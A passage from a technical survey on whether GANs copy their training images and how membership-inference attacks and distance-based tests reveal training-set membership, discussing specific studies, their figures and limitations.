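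Training a separate model without each image would take far too long, so van den Burg and Williams divided the data into ten parts, trained ten models that each left out one part, and repeated this ten times with new divisions. Each image was in the training data for 90 of the 100 models and left out for the other ten.

When the score was applied to variational autoencoders, one handwritten digit had a log-probability of about −178 if the model was trained without it and −97 if it was trained with it, so including the digit raised its probability by a factor of around 10³⁵. The model then gave it about the same probability as other examples of the same digit. On celebrity faces, the score was not strongly related to whether generated samples came closer to an image than held-out photographs did, so a nearest-neighbour test can't replace it.

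We can't calculate this score directly for a GAN, because a GAN provides samples but no formula for the probability density of an image. If a generator turns 100 latent numbers into 3,072 pixel values, its outputs form a surface of at most 100 dimensions in a 3,072-dimensional space. A real photograph almost certainly lies off that surface, where the density is zero whether or not the photograph was in the training set. The score would then be the difference between two logarithms of zero, which is undefined.

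A Parzen window estimate approximates a generator's density by placing a small Gaussian cloud around every generated sample. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to evaluate their first GANs, while acknowledging that it varies a lot and works poorly in high dimensions. Theis and colleagues showed that it can mislead: on handwritten digits, samples from the true distribution scored 243, while a crude model based on clustering scored 313. Since the estimate can rank a crude model above the true distribution, it is unlikely to detect the effect of one missing photograph.

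In principle, we could train many GANs, some with a particular photograph in the training set and some without it, and compare how often their samples land near it. We would still need a distance threshold, and enough samples from every GAN to detect rare near matches.

### Defining a copy point by point

Bhattacharjee and colleagues define copying around each training image separately, so that bad samples elsewhere can't cancel it out. A generated sample x′ is a copy of training image x if some ball B, centred on x, contains x′ and satisfies

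$$p_g(B)\ge\lambda\,p_{\text{data}}(B)\qquad\text{and}\qquad p_{\text{data}}(B)\le\gamma$$

A generated image counts as a copy if it lies in a ball around a training image that meets two conditions. The generator must produce images in the ball at least λ times as often as they occur in the population, and the ball must contain no more than a small share γ of the population. Suppose λ is 20, γ is 0.00025, and a ball around photograph 417 contains one in 10,000 real faces but one in 100 generated faces. The ball meets both conditions, so every generated face inside it is a copy. The data-copy rate is the share of all generated samples that are copies of some training image.

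Under this definition, a generator that matches the population exactly has a copy rate of zero, even if it sometimes produces a face very similar to a training photograph. A generator that picks training photographs at random has a rate of 100%. The distance threshold varies between regions, because a ball can be larger where real images are sparse.

To estimate the rate, their algorithm finds the largest ball that meets both conditions around each training image, then draws new samples from the generator and counts how many fall inside any of these balls. We can estimate the share of the generator's output that falls inside a ball by sampling. The population's share is harder to estimate, because a small ball may contain no real image except the one at its centre. The algorithm therefore measures the share in a larger ball and scales it down, assuming that the share shrinks in proportion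 to rᵏ, where r is the ball's radius and k is the number of dimensions in which the data really vary.

The estimate is very sensitive to k. Halving the radius divides the share by 1,024 if k is 10 and by 4,096 if k is 12. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that detecting copying requires some assumption of smoothness, because without one the number of real examples needed can be arbitrarily large.

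In two dimensions the method worked well. It was tested on a generator built to sometimes copy one of 20 points from its 2,000 training points and otherwise produce points that were too spread out. The method detected the copying when copies made up 10% of the samples. Meehan and colleagues' test missed the copying even at 40% when it treated the data as one cell, and with 20 cells it detected the copying only once it reached 30%.

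Copying is much harder to measure in images. The theoretical guarantee requires a number of generated samples that grows with the square of the training set's size, and for 50,000 images that square alone is 2.5 billion. The definition also excludes the colour-filtered copies mentioned earlier, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge.

This definition doesn't entirely avoid the Gaussian objection either. At the centre of the data, the narrow generator's density is 0.7⁻¹⁰, or about 35, times the population's. A training point close enough to the centre would therefore count as copied with λ = 20, although the generator never saw it. Only about one training point in 4,000 would be that close, but more would count with a smaller λ. Applying the same definition to held-out points would show how much of the measured copy rate comes from concentration alone.

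| Test | Question it answers | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour picture | Does the closest training image look the same as the sample? | Shifted, mirrored or recoloured copies pass |
| Thresholded copy rate | How many samples are within a set distance of a training image? | The result depends on the threshold, and small samples miss rare copies |
| Latent recovery | Can the generator reproduce training images better than held-out ones? | The search can fail, and the median hides a few memorised images |
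| Data-copying test | Are samples closer to the training set than held-out images are? | A generator that concentrates where data are dense looks like a copier |
| Swap test | Do samples favour the training images over others from the same source? | It needs a random held-out split, and detects other overfitting unless limited to near-duplicates |
| Leave-one-out score | How much more likely does an image become when the model trains on it? | It needs a probability density, which GANs don't provide |
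| Pointwise definition | How many samples fall where the generator overproduces images like one training example? | It needs reliable estimates of how common real images are in tiny regions |

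## Whether trained GANs reproduce training examples

Ordinary GANs do reproduce training images. Copies can make up most of a generator's output when the training set is small, and a few turn up among a million samples even when it is large. Much of the belief that GANs don't copy comes from experiments that used large training sets or drew few samples.

### Tests on large training sets

Much of the early evidence against copying came from latent recovery, the search for the latent vector that best reproduces a given image. In 2019, *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery* applied this method to three GANs trained on 26,000 celebrity faces. All three reproduced held-out faces almost as well as training faces. The paper also tested generators trained with a reconstruction loss, which compares their output directly with training images, either alone or alongside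 a discriminator.

| Generator | Training faces | Gap in median error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, an early and widely used GAN | 26,000 | 1.8% | 0.94 |
| GAN with a gradient penalty | 26,000 | 0.7% | 0.46 |
| Progressive GAN, for high-resolution faces | 26,000 | 2.2% | 0.22 |
| Reconstruction loss only | 1,024 | 75.9% | about 0 |
| Reconstruction loss only | 8,192 | 17.5% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
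| Reconstruction loss only | 26,000 | 3.7% | 0.21 |
| Reconstruction loss and discriminator | 1,024 | 26.8% | about 0 |
| Reconstruction loss and discriminator | 8,192 | 16.1% | 3 × 10⁻²⁷ |
| Reconstruction loss and discriminator | 26,000 | 1.9% | 0.13 |

The paper concluded that overfitting is undetectable in ordinary GANs but detectable in generators with a reconstruction loss. However, all three ordinary GANs in the table were trained on 26,000 faces, and at that size the test detected no overfitting in the other generators either. The generator with only a reconstruction loss was trained explicitly to reproduce every face, so indirect access to the training data can't explain its result. More likely, 26,000 faces were too many for any of these networks to memorise detectably.

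The researchers did not include an ordinary GAN trained on 1,024 faces for comparison. They chose large training sets because GAN image quality drops sharply on small ones, and they could not train a good GAN on about 256 images. Their result therefore covers only the conditions in which copying is least likely.

The other tests of ordinary GANs also detected no memorisation. DCGANs trained on bedrooms, towers, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 gave p-values between 0.07 and 0.54, above the paper's 1% cutoff. The researchers also tested whether Progressive GAN had memorised parts of faces, by recovering only the eyes or only the mouth. The p-values were 0.055 for eyes and 0.69 for mouths.

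A GAN trained on pictures of towers produced a clearly recognisable Eiffel Tower. A generator can learn what a particular building looks like from many photographs of it without copying any of them, and a test for copies of individual photographs would not detect this.

### What a reconstruction loss changes

The generators that combined both losses came with a second network, an encoder E, which turns a photograph into a latent vector. The generator has to turn that vector back into the same photograph while also satisfying the discriminator. Its loss is

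$$\sum_i\lVert G(E(x_i))-x_i\rVert^2+\text{adversarial loss}$$

The first term puts the photograph x_i directly into the generator's update, so the generator could learn from it even if the discriminator gave every image the same score.

The added loss also pairs each photograph with its own latent vector, which an ordinary GAN does not do. Each time the photograph appears in training, the generator therefore gets the same target for nearly the same vector.

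CycleGAN, which translates images from one category to another, departs even further from an ordinary GAN. One of its generators might turn a summer landscape into a winter one and another turn it back, and the loss penalises any difference between the original photograph and the result. The generators therefore take real photographs as input, and their loss uses those photographs too. For CycleGANs trained on faces, the gap was 47.5% with 256 images and 26.2% with 4,096. For those trained on landscapes, it was 36.8% with 256 images and 37.8% with 512.

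These gaps don't show that the generator alone had memorised anything. For CycleGAN and the generators with an encoder, the researchers used the trained networks' reconstructions instead of searching for the best latent vector. An encoder may choose a poor latent vector for an unfamiliar face even when the generator could reproduce the face from a better vector. In that case, the gap reflects overfitting in the encoder. The generators with only a reconstruction loss don't have this problem, because the researchers did search for their latent vectors.

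One-step generators distilled from diffusion models are a newer example of mixed training. The original diffusion model learned directly from the training images, so using it to train the generator adds a second source of information about those images, besides the discriminator. Peng and colleagues did not count copies, so their results can't show whether this kind of training leads to more copying.

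### Copies on small training sets

Feng and colleagues tested GANs on small training sets, which the latent-recovery study had left out. They trained two large GANs, BigGAN and StyleGAN2, on random subsets of three image collections, using 200 to 8,000 celebrity faces, 200 to 30,000 bedrooms, and 1,000 to 8,189 flowers. They followed each GAN's original training procedure, without fixing the latent vectors or adding a reconstruction loss.

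They then drew 1,024 samples from each generator and found the training image nearest to each sample by pixel distance. Their replication rate, P, is the share of samples whose distance is at most a threshold α.

Pixel distance misses shifted and recoloured copies, which is a serious weakness in a test meant to show that a GAN doesn't copy. Feng and colleagues wanted to show that GANs do copy, so missing some copies only made copying harder for them to demonstrate.

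For images of 128 × 128 pixels, the threshold α was 8,000, the loosest value that agreed with how people judged copies. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, this allows a typical difference of about 36 levels per value, so a copy could still be noticeably blurred or noisy.

On the smallest subsets, both GANs produced almost exact copies. The supplement to *When does GAN replicate?* (2021) reports that with 1,000 flower images, 919 of BigGAN's 1,024 samples (89.75%) and 646 of StyleGAN2's (63.08%) counted as copies at a threshold of 10,000, which is looser than the main one. The rates at the main threshold can't be higher, but the supplement describes even the looser matches as nearly perfect.

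Matching by Inception classifier features gave rates similar to those from pixel matching for the same generators, with 87.11% for BigGAN and 66.89% for StyleGAN2. This similarity doesn't corroborate the pixel results, because the researchers had chosen the feature threshold to give a comparable rate. A human rater also rejected about 60% of BigGAN's feature matches and 94% of StyleGAN2's as wrong.

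These results refute the strong claim that a GAN generator cannot copy training images because it never receives them. Two standard designs copied them after ordinary training, when given newly drawn latent vectors. Having to spread copies across the latent space did not prevent copying either, at least with 1,000 flower images.

### How copying declines with more data

Feng and colleagues found that copying became rarer as the training set grew and as its images became more complex. They measured complexity by intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many independent ways the images vary. The estimate depends on how fast the distance from an image to its farthest included neighbour grows as more neighbours are included. In m dimensions, doubling the number of neighbours multiplies this distance by about 2^(1/m). For the 1,000 flowers, the estimated dimension was 22, so doubling the number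 of neighbours increased the distance by about 3%.

With 1,000 images in each set, the estimated complexity was 17.3 for faces, 20.8 for bedrooms and 22.0 for flowers. But the estimate also rises with the size of the set, from 11.9 for 200 faces to 23.3 for 8,000. The variety of human faces doesn't depend on how many photographs someone has collected, so the estimate partly reflects the number of images. Only comparisons between sets of the same size can separate that effect from real differences in variety.

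The paper describes copying as decaying exponentially with both complexity and dataset size. For size, its own formulas imply something different. It fits the replication rate as an exponential function of the intrinsic dimension μ, and the number of images n as another exponential function of μ. Leaving out the constants that don't affect the shape of the curve, we have

$$P\propto e^{-k\mu}\quad\text{and}\quad n\propto e^{\beta\mu}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad P\propto n^{-k/\beta}$$

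where k and β are positive constants. This is a power law in n. Under exponential decay, every additional 1,000 images would reduce copying by the same factor, whereas under a power law it takes a doubling of the dataset to do so. If k/β were 1, for example, going from 1,000 to 2,000 images would halve the rate, but halving it again would take another 2,000 images, and the next halving another 4,000. Copies would become rare on large datasets without disappearing.

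The data are too sparse to establish the exact curve. StyleGAN2 was trained on flower datasets of only three sizes, and a curve with three adjustable constants can usually pass close to three points. The printed constants also can't be right, because they give a copy rate of almost zero for BigGAN on 1,000 flowers at the looser threshold, where the measured rate was 89.75%. The downward trend doesn't depend on these constants, since the researchers measured the rate separately at each size.

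Feng and colleagues hoped that someone collecting a new dataset could train a GAN on a small part of it and predict how many images would be enough to avoid copying. From the smallest subset alone, they predicted the replication rate with a typical error of 2.4 percentage points. Their predictions of the required number of images were much less reliable, with a typical error of about 1,600 images across all combinations of GAN and dataset, but nearly 15 million for BigGAN on bedrooms. When the replication rate is close to zero, a tiny change in it corresponds to a huge change in the predicted number of images.

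Both GANs also appeared to copy handwritten digits, even when trained on the full MNIST collection. Feng and colleagues attributed this to the simplicity of the images, whose intrinsic dimension of 12.7 was close to that of just 200 faces. But they didn't measure how often held-out images fall within the threshold. Although a new flower photograph is unlikely to match one of 1,000 others almost pixel for pixel, a newly written 1 could easily match one of the thousands of 1s in the training set. The digit result may therefore include many chance matches.

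People sometimes gave high ratings to the copies from the smallest training sets, so you can't tell from image quality when copying stops. Someone who trains a GAN on a few hundred photographs and gets excellent pictures therefore has reason to suspect copying.

### GANs that did not copy

Majhi and Bagchi tested seven GANs trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 and found no copies among 500 samples from each, even with only 50 training images. Diffusion models trained on similar subsets copied heavily until the subset reached about 1,000 images.

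| Training images | Copies in 500 GAN samples | Copies in 500 diffusion samples |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | not tested |
| 100 | 0 | 483 |
| 200 | 0 in both runs | 401 and 394 |
| 500 | 0 | 103 |
| 1,000 | 0 | at most 6 |
| 50,000 | 0 | 0 |

The two kinds of model differ clearly only on small training sets. When trained on 100 images, the diffusion model reproduced 96 of them. When trained on 1,000, it made few copies after the usual 100,000 training steps, but it made 24 when Majhi and Bagchi trained it for 300,000.

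Majhi and Bagchi's GAN made no copies when trained on 50 images, although Feng and colleagues' GANs copied most of the time with 1,000. The two groups defined a copy differently. Majhi and Bagchi's threshold was a quarter of the typical distance between neighbouring real images, so it might have excluded rough copies. However, the difference in definitions explains only a small part of the discrepancy.

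A separate check by Majhi and Bagchi limits how many samples could have been rough copies. They added noise to 200 training images, up to 80% of the typical distance between neighbours, and every noisy copy was still nearer to a training image than to a held-out one. For the GAN with 50 training images, only 83.6% of samples were nearer to a training image. If the samples that weren't rough copies were equally likely to be nearer to either set, at most about two-thirds of all samples could have been rough copies, since 0.67 + 0.33/2 is about 0.84. For the larger training sets, samples showed no clear tendency to be nearer to training images, so a looser threshold is unlikely to have revealed copying on the scale that Feng and colleagues found. However, blur might affect these distances differently from random noise.

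Resolution is an even less likely explanation. Majhi and Bagchi's images were 32 × 32 pixels, so their generator had far fewer values to reproduce than Feng and colleagues' did at 128 × 128. Feng and colleagues also trained StyleGAN2 on flowers at 256 × 256 pixels and saw the same decline with dataset size. GANs have also copied at 32 × 32 pixels, in the study with fixed latent vectors and in searches of a million samples.

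Majhi and Bagchi's generator was small, with 1.2 million parameters, compared with 3.9 million for their diffusion model. It probably still had enough capacity to store the training images, because it had more parameters than the images had pixel values (153,600 for 50 CIFAR-10 images and 614,400 for 200). But a small network may have more trouble learning to switch abruptly from one stored image to another, which it must do to copy training images from fresh latent vectors.

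Training itself seems the most likely cause. One of Majhi and Bagchi's GANs trained on 200 images produced samples farther from the real images than the real images were from one another. A generator that can't yet produce convincing images is unlikely to produce copies. The paper doesn't state the GANs' architecture or training time, so we can't tell whether the GANs needed more training or had failed in some other way.

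*Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) found that GANs trained to imitate three clusters of points in 1,024 dimensions produced samples farther from the training set when they had fewer training points. An overfitted discriminator could explain this result, which may seem surprising because a smaller set contains less to memorise. BigGAN and StyleGAN2 evidently avoided this problem in some of Feng and colleagues' experiments.

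The choice of images may also matter, since CIFAR-10 mixes frogs, ships and lorries, while each of Feng and colleagues' collections shows a single kind of subject. Neither group trained GANs on the other's data.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations in one experiment by training StyleGAN2 and the 1.2-million-parameter GAN on the same CIFAR-10 subsets of 50 to 1,000 images, continuing well past the point of best image quality, and counting copies throughout with both groups' thresholds. If the small GAN started to copy late in training, Majhi and Bagchi had probably stopped too early. If only StyleGAN2 copied, and the small GAN's images were equally good, the cause would be the network's size or design. Counting near matches to held-out images as well would show how many copies to expect by chance.

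Majhi and Bagchi found no copies in their GANs' outputs, which is weak evidence that adversarial training itself prevents copying. They compared one small GAN design with one larger diffusion design, and their autoencoders also made no copies, even though they received the training images directly.

### Searching a million samples

On a large training set, 500 samples are too few to find rare copies. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* drew 2²⁰ samples (just over a million) from each of five GANs and two diffusion models, which other researchers had already trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The search used the paper's calibrated distance and counted each reproduced training image only once.

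| Model | Kind | Training images reproduced | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-ADA | GAN | 150 | 2.9 |
| DiffBigGAN | GAN | 57 | 4.6 |
| E2GAN | GAN | 95 | 11.3 |
| NDA | GAN | 70 | 12.6 |
| WGAN-ALP | GAN | 49 | 13.0 |
| OpenAI-DDPM | Diffusion | 301 | 2.9 |
| DDPM | Diffusion | 232 | 3.2 |

StyleGAN-ADA and OpenAI-DDPM have the same FID, but the diffusion model reproduced twice as many training images. This difference is modest compared with Majhi and Bagchi's 401 copies to none, and it comes from one pair of models that different groups trained in different ways. The comparison fits the view that diffusion models copy more, but it can't show that the discriminator's indirect signal is the reason.

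StyleGAN-ADA reproduced one distinct training image for roughly every 7,000 samples. At that rate, 500 samples would have only about a 7% chance of including a copy, or somewhat more if some images appeared repeatedly. For OpenAI-DDPM, the chance is about 13%. Majhi and Bagchi found no copies from either kind of model on the full dataset, as we would expect at these rates, so their result doesn't conflict with the larger search.

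The best GAN reproduced three times as many images as the worst, and the researchers concluded that better generative models tend to copy more. But the GAN with the second-best FID reproduced fewer images than two GANs with much worse scores, so the relationship is loose, and five GANs are too few to measure it well.

GANs and diffusion models also tend to reproduce the same training images. The researchers trained a StyleGAN on half of CIFAR-10 and found that it copied 361 images. Of these, 244 were among the 1,280 that their diffusion models had reproduced, whereas chance would predict an overlap of about ten. The two totals aren't comparable, because the 1,280 came from sixteen diffusion models, each trained on a different random half of the data.

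The large overlap suggests that some images are easy to copy whether a model learns from them directly or through a discriminator. Near-duplicates in the training set may be part of the reason. When the researchers removed 5,275 images that closely resembled others and retrained a diffusion model, the number of copied images fell from 1,280 to 986. They didn't repeat this with a GAN.

The overlap could also include images that are easy to match by accident. Chance resemblances are more likely with a million samples, and an image that one model happens to match may be easy for another to match too. One could check this with the StyleGAN trained on half of CIFAR-10. If its samples matched far fewer images in the unused half than in the half it trained on, most of the 361 matches would have to be real copies.

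### Rejecting near-copies during training

Since GANs can copy, some researchers have tried to prevent it during training. *Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection* (2022) proposes a simple change to the generator's update. The method converts each generated image and every training image into a list of features, f, using the Inception classifier. It then calculates

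$$d(x)=\min_i\left(1-\frac{f(x)\cdot f(x_i)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert f(x_i)\rVert}\right)$$

which is zero when the generated image's features point in exactly the same direction as those of a training image. If d is below a threshold τ, the method discards the sample and draws another latent vector. Only samples that pass this check update the generator, while the discriminator still trains on all of them.

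The method assumes that once a sample is close enough to a real image, moving it closer makes it a better copy but doesn't improve its visual quality. To test this, the researchers sorted 5,000 generated CIFAR-10 images by their distance from the training set. Over the whole range, closer images generally looked better. Among the closest fifth, they saw no difference in quality.

Discarding a sample stops the discriminator from pulling it closer to the training image but doesn't push it away, because a discarded sample adds nothing to the generator's update. Updates from other samples can still move it, since all samples share the generator's parameters. The check also gives the generator a little information about the training set that doesn't pass through the discriminator, but only whether a sample is too close.

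The researchers trained three GANs on CIFAR-10 and scored them with C_T, Meehan and colleagues' data-copying statistic. For BigGAN, raising the threshold τ to 0.13 moved C_T closer to zero, which means less measured copying, without worsening FID. Higher thresholds reduced quality, and C_T was still negative at 0.16. Searching for the nearest training image at every update roughly doubled training time.

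Rejection mainly affected the categories with the most negative scores, such as cars and ships, and left those with positive scores almost unchanged. Randomly altering the images the discriminator receives did not have the same benefit. Before rejection, the BigGAN trained with such alterations had the most negative C_T of the three GANs. Alterations that improve the generated images therefore don't necessarily make them less similar to the training set.

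A threshold of 0.13 excludes many images that are not near-duplicates. CIFAR-10 training images were on average 0.15 from their nearest neighbour, so many real photographs are probably within 0.13 of another. During training, the method would therefore discard many legitimate new images even from a generator that matched the population perfectly, and it could push that generator away from the parts of the population where images are most alike.

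The scores don't show that the generator made fewer copies, either. C_T also changes when a generator spreads its samples more widely, and the comparison images came from CIFAR-10.1, whose creators had removed near-duplicates of the training images. That removal makes generated images look closer to the training set by comparison. The improvement persisted with other comparison sets and other feature networks, so the samples probably did move away from the training images. Testing whether rejection prevents copying would require counting how many training images are reproduced in a million samples, with and without rejection.

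## What a generator reveals without copying

A generator that never copies can still reveal who was in its training set. Suppose a GAN was trained on the records of patients at an HIV clinic. Anyone who can determine that a particular man's record was among them learns his diagnosis, even if no generated record resembles his.

Membership inference is working out, from a model or its samples, whether a given example was in the training set. An attack scores each candidate example and flags those above some threshold as members. Its true-positive rate is the share of members it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of non-members it flags.

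Average accuracy is a poor measure of how much harm an attack does. For example, two attacks might each be tested on 1,000 patients from the training set and 1,000 other people. The first flags 600 of the patients and 400 of the others, so it is right about 60% of people, but 40% of those it flags were not in the training set. The second flags 20 patients and nobody else. It is right about only 51% of people, yet it exposes 20 patients with certainty. Recent studies therefore report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, often 1%, where random guessing would find 1% of the training-set members.

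### Finding training genomes with a detector

*Black-Box Training Data Identification in GANs via Detector Networks* assumes an attacker who has generated samples and some fresh real examples from the same population, but neither of the GAN's networks. The attacker trains a new network, the detector, to distinguish the generated samples from the fresh ones. With enough data and capacity, its score for an example x would approach

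$$f^*(x)=\frac{p_g(x)}{p_g(x)+p_{\text{data}}(x)}$$

This is the optimal discriminator's formula with the roles of real and generated examples swapped, and the real examples are not the ones the GAN trained on. A high score means the generator produces examples like x more often than they occur in the population. Generators probably do this most around their training examples, so the attacker treats a high score as a sign that x was in the training set.

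The study proves that the ideal detector is the best possible attack if the generator draws from the population with probability β and from its training set otherwise. An attack with false-positive rate α and true-positive rate TPR then flags a share βα + (1 − β)·TPR of the generated samples. With α and β fixed, this share depends only on TPR, so the best detector of generated samples is also the best detector of members. But such a generator copies outright part of the time, so the theorem only suggests why the attack might work on one that doesn't.

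The researchers tested it on human genomes, each represented by 805, 5,000 or 10,000 positions where people's DNA commonly differs. They trained GANs with the original design on the genomes of 3,000 people from one database, and Wasserstein GANs on those of 6,500 people from another. An augmented detector also used the candidate's distances to generated and fresh genomes, and an estimate of how the densities of those two groups compare at the candidate. The table gives the share of members found at a 1% false-positive rate, averaged over 11 training runs.

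| GAN and number of positions | Distance to nearest generated genome | The same, minus distance to nearest fresh genome | Detector | Augmented detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 805 | 1.0% | 7.8% | 1.9% | 5.3% |
| Original, 5,000 | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Original, 10,000 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| Wasserstein, 805 | 0.9% | 1.5% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Wasserstein, 5,000 | 0.9% | 1.6% | 3.0% | 6.4% |
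| Wasserstein, 10,000 | 1.4% | 2.1% | 3.3% | 6.1% |

A genome's distance to the nearest generated genome is by itself almost no evidence of whether the GAN trained on it, because a common genome is close to many generated ones either way. Subtracting its distance to the nearest fresh genome partly corrects for this.

At a rate of 6.4%, the attack finds 32 of 500 members and wrongly flags 5 of 500 non-members, so about 86% of the people it flags are members. This assumes that half the candidates are members. If only one in a hundred were, about 94% of the people flagged would be non-members. The attack is therefore a threat mainly when the attacker already has some reason to suspect a person was included, or when it still works at much lower false-positive rates. The study reports finding up to 1.9% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate, but with 500 non-members per test, that rate amounts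 to an average of half a false positive per run, so the figure is noisy.

The researchers generated about a million genomes from the same GANs, compared each one position by position with its nearest training genome, and found no exact copies. A genome that matched a training genome at 9,999 of 10,000 positions would also have passed this check, so it doesn't rule out near-duplicates.

Images leaked less. For four GANs trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the best attack identified 2.2% of members (images used in training) at a 1% false-positive rate. Chance may account for some of this, because it is the highest of 28 results and the test used at most 1,000 non-members.

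### Attacks before 2023

The first membership attacks on generative models used the discriminator. In *LOGAN*, Hayes, Melis and colleagues (2017) trained a DCGAN on 6,000 of the 60,000 CIFAR-10 images. They then scored all 60,000 with its discriminator and guessed that the 6,000 highest-scoring images were the training images. After 400 passes through the training data, every guess was right, whereas random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

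An attacker with only generated samples trained a second GAN to imitate the first, then used the second GAN's discriminator to guess which images were in the training set. This attack was right 37% of the time. The original discriminator could identify the whole training set, but much less of that information reached the samples, at least in a form the attack could use. So the generator's indirect access to the training images seems to filter out some information about individual images, though far from all of it.

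The discriminator of BEGAN, a GAN with a different design, revealed less, identifying only 19% of the CIFAR-10 training images. Developers normally discard the discriminator after training, but those who publish it so that others can continue training the GAN may reveal which examples were in the training set. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Membership Inference on Generative Music* (2025) warns that this can happen even when the generator generalises well.

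*GAN-Leaks* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2019) showed that attacks using only generated samples can be very accurate when the training set is small. The attack measured the distance from a candidate image to its nearest generated sample, then subtracted the same distance for a reference GAN trained on other data. For two GANs trained on up to 512 celebrity faces, the AUC was above 0.95, so the attack nearly always ranked a training face above a held-out one. Feng and colleagues found that GANs can copy training sets of that size, so some of this success may come from copies. Accuracy fell as the training set grew, but an attack that used the generator's parameters to search for the latent vector that best reproduced the candidate still worked at 20,000 faces.

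### Recognising a person

Chen and colleagues also found that the GANs leaked more when the training set contained every available photograph of each person in it. An attacker might only want to know whether a certain person, rather than a particular photograph, was in the training data.

Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2021), in *This Person (Probably) Exists*, tested this with a face recogniser that could name 8,631 people. They trained it on different photographs from those the GAN received. They then generated about 17,000 faces, assigned each to the person it most resembled, and flagged people who came up unusually often. The results for StyleGAN at the stricter of their two thresholds were:

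| People in the training set | Photographs | Flagged people who were in it | Expected by guessing | Share of training people found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10,000 | 24.6% | 0.35% | 56.7% |
| 111 | 40,000 | 69.5% | 1.3% | 36.9% |
| 220 | 80,000 | 75.5% | 2.5% | 16.8% |
| 880 | 320,000 | 14.3% | 10.2% | 0.3% |

With 220 people in the training set, the attack flagged 49 as members, 37 of whom were. With 880, it flagged 21, three of whom were members, when guessing would have found about two, so members of the larger set were hard to identify.

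It did not hide people with many more photographs than everyone else. In another test, 80 people had 300 photographs each and 2,000 others had 20 each. The attack flagged 32 people, including 18 of the 80 with 300 photographs.

A generator can reveal who was in its training set without copying any photograph. The generated faces showed people from the training set in new poses and lighting, much as the GAN trained on pictures of towers had learned what the Eiffel Tower looks like. A test for copied photographs would not flag these images, but the people shown in them might still reasonably object.

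Longer training made the leak worse. After about 17,000 updates, StyleGAN's FID stopped improving, but the attack's precision kept rising. Webster and colleagues suggest stopping training when FID levels off.

### Why synthetic tables pass the distance test

Companies and hospitals often share synthetic tables, in which each row is an invented person. To show that a table is safe, they commonly measure how far each synthetic row is from its nearest training row, called the distance to closest record. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) finds that similarity measures like this are the most common privacy metrics for synthetic data in medicine. *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* (2023) describes companies that call data "truly anonymous" if it passes three such tests.

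In the usual version of the test, a synthetic table passes if the 5th percentile of its rows' distances from the training rows is at least as large as that of held-out real rows. In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) applied this test to more than 10,000 synthetic tables from three older kinds of generator, including CTGAN, a GAN for tables, and found that every table passed in seven of the nine combinations of generator and dataset. They then attacked the 100 most isolated records in each dataset. In most combinations, the attack's AUC was at least 0.6 for a significant fraction of these records, and for some it exceeded 0.8.

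The most exposed record in a set of 48,842 US census records belonged to the only person whose native country was "Holland-Netherlands". That value appeared in 92% of the synthetic tables CTGAN produced after training on a table containing this person, and in none when another record took the person's place. An attacker could infer whether the person was in the training table by looking for the value. This gives an AUC of 0.96, slightly better than the 0.94 that Yao and colleagues got from a trained attack.

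This is the clearest case of a GAN revealing membership without copying. The synthetic rows with the country value that revealed membership were not the closest to the real person's row, because country is only one of 15 columns. However, CTGAN software usually takes its list of possible values from the training table, so the information may have reached the output here without passing through the discriminator.

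Distance tests have other flaws. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) argues that the distance to closest record is averaged over people, although privacy has to hold for each of them, and that it overstates the risk where real records are naturally close together. Deleting synthetic rows that match a real one can also create a leak. If a generator would normally produce a combination of values many times, and that combination is missing from a very large synthetic table, an observer can infer that someone in the training set had it. *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* (2021) therefore advises against such filters. It proposes measuring the share of synthetic rows whose nearest neighbour is a training row rather than a held-out row, with equally many of each. This avoids false alarms where real records are naturally close together,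 but a share calculated over the whole table would still miss a leak about one person.

### How serious the leaks are

Many of these attacks are weak on large training sets, and there is a theorem to go with the observation. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* bounds the AUC of any attack that uses samples alone:

$$\text{AUC}\le \tfrac12+r-\tfrac{r^2}{2}$$

Here r is the total variation distance between the generator's distribution and the population's, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two assign to the same event. If r is 0.1, the AUC is at most 0.595. For GANs that meet certain conditions, the paper's bound on r shrinks in proportion to m^(−1/4), where m is the number of training examples, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many examples.

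I don't find this very reassuring. Even with r at 0.1, the bound would still allow an attack that could find 11% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, more than any attack on the genome GANs achieved. The proof also relies on an assumption about how training selects the generator's parameters, which the paper calls unlikely to hold strictly. For an ordinary image generator, r is 1 because the outputs lie on a thin surface that real photographs almost never touch, so the bound allows a perfect attack.

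GANs have so far leaked less about their training data than other models. *Reconstruction and Membership Inference Attacks against Generative Models* (2019) found them less vulnerable than variational autoencoders and recommended them partly for that reason. The detector study also reports weaker leakage than earlier work found for autoencoders and diffusion models, but leaves open whether GANs are more private or the attacks are still too weak.

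Weak evidence about single examples can also add up. The 2019 paper considers a regulator who wants to know whether a company trained on a whole dataset. Suppose the attack scores members a tenth of a standard deviation higher than non-members on average. The AUC for one image is then about 0.53. If the scores are independent, averaging them over 400 images raises it to about 0.92.

Outside an experiment, it is harder to prove that someone's record was in the training data. The researchers in these studies knew whose records were used and could compare those people with similar people who were left out. A patient who suspects a hospital of training on their records has no such comparison group. Majhi and Bagchi cite a 2025 argument by Zhang and colleagues that nobody can prove membership in the training data unless someone randomised the data before training. This requirement limits what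 the patient can prove in court more than what an attacker can guess.

### What differential privacy adds

Differential privacy limits every such attack at once. If we take the event E in its definition to be "the attack flags this record", we get

$$\text{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\text{FPR}+\delta$$

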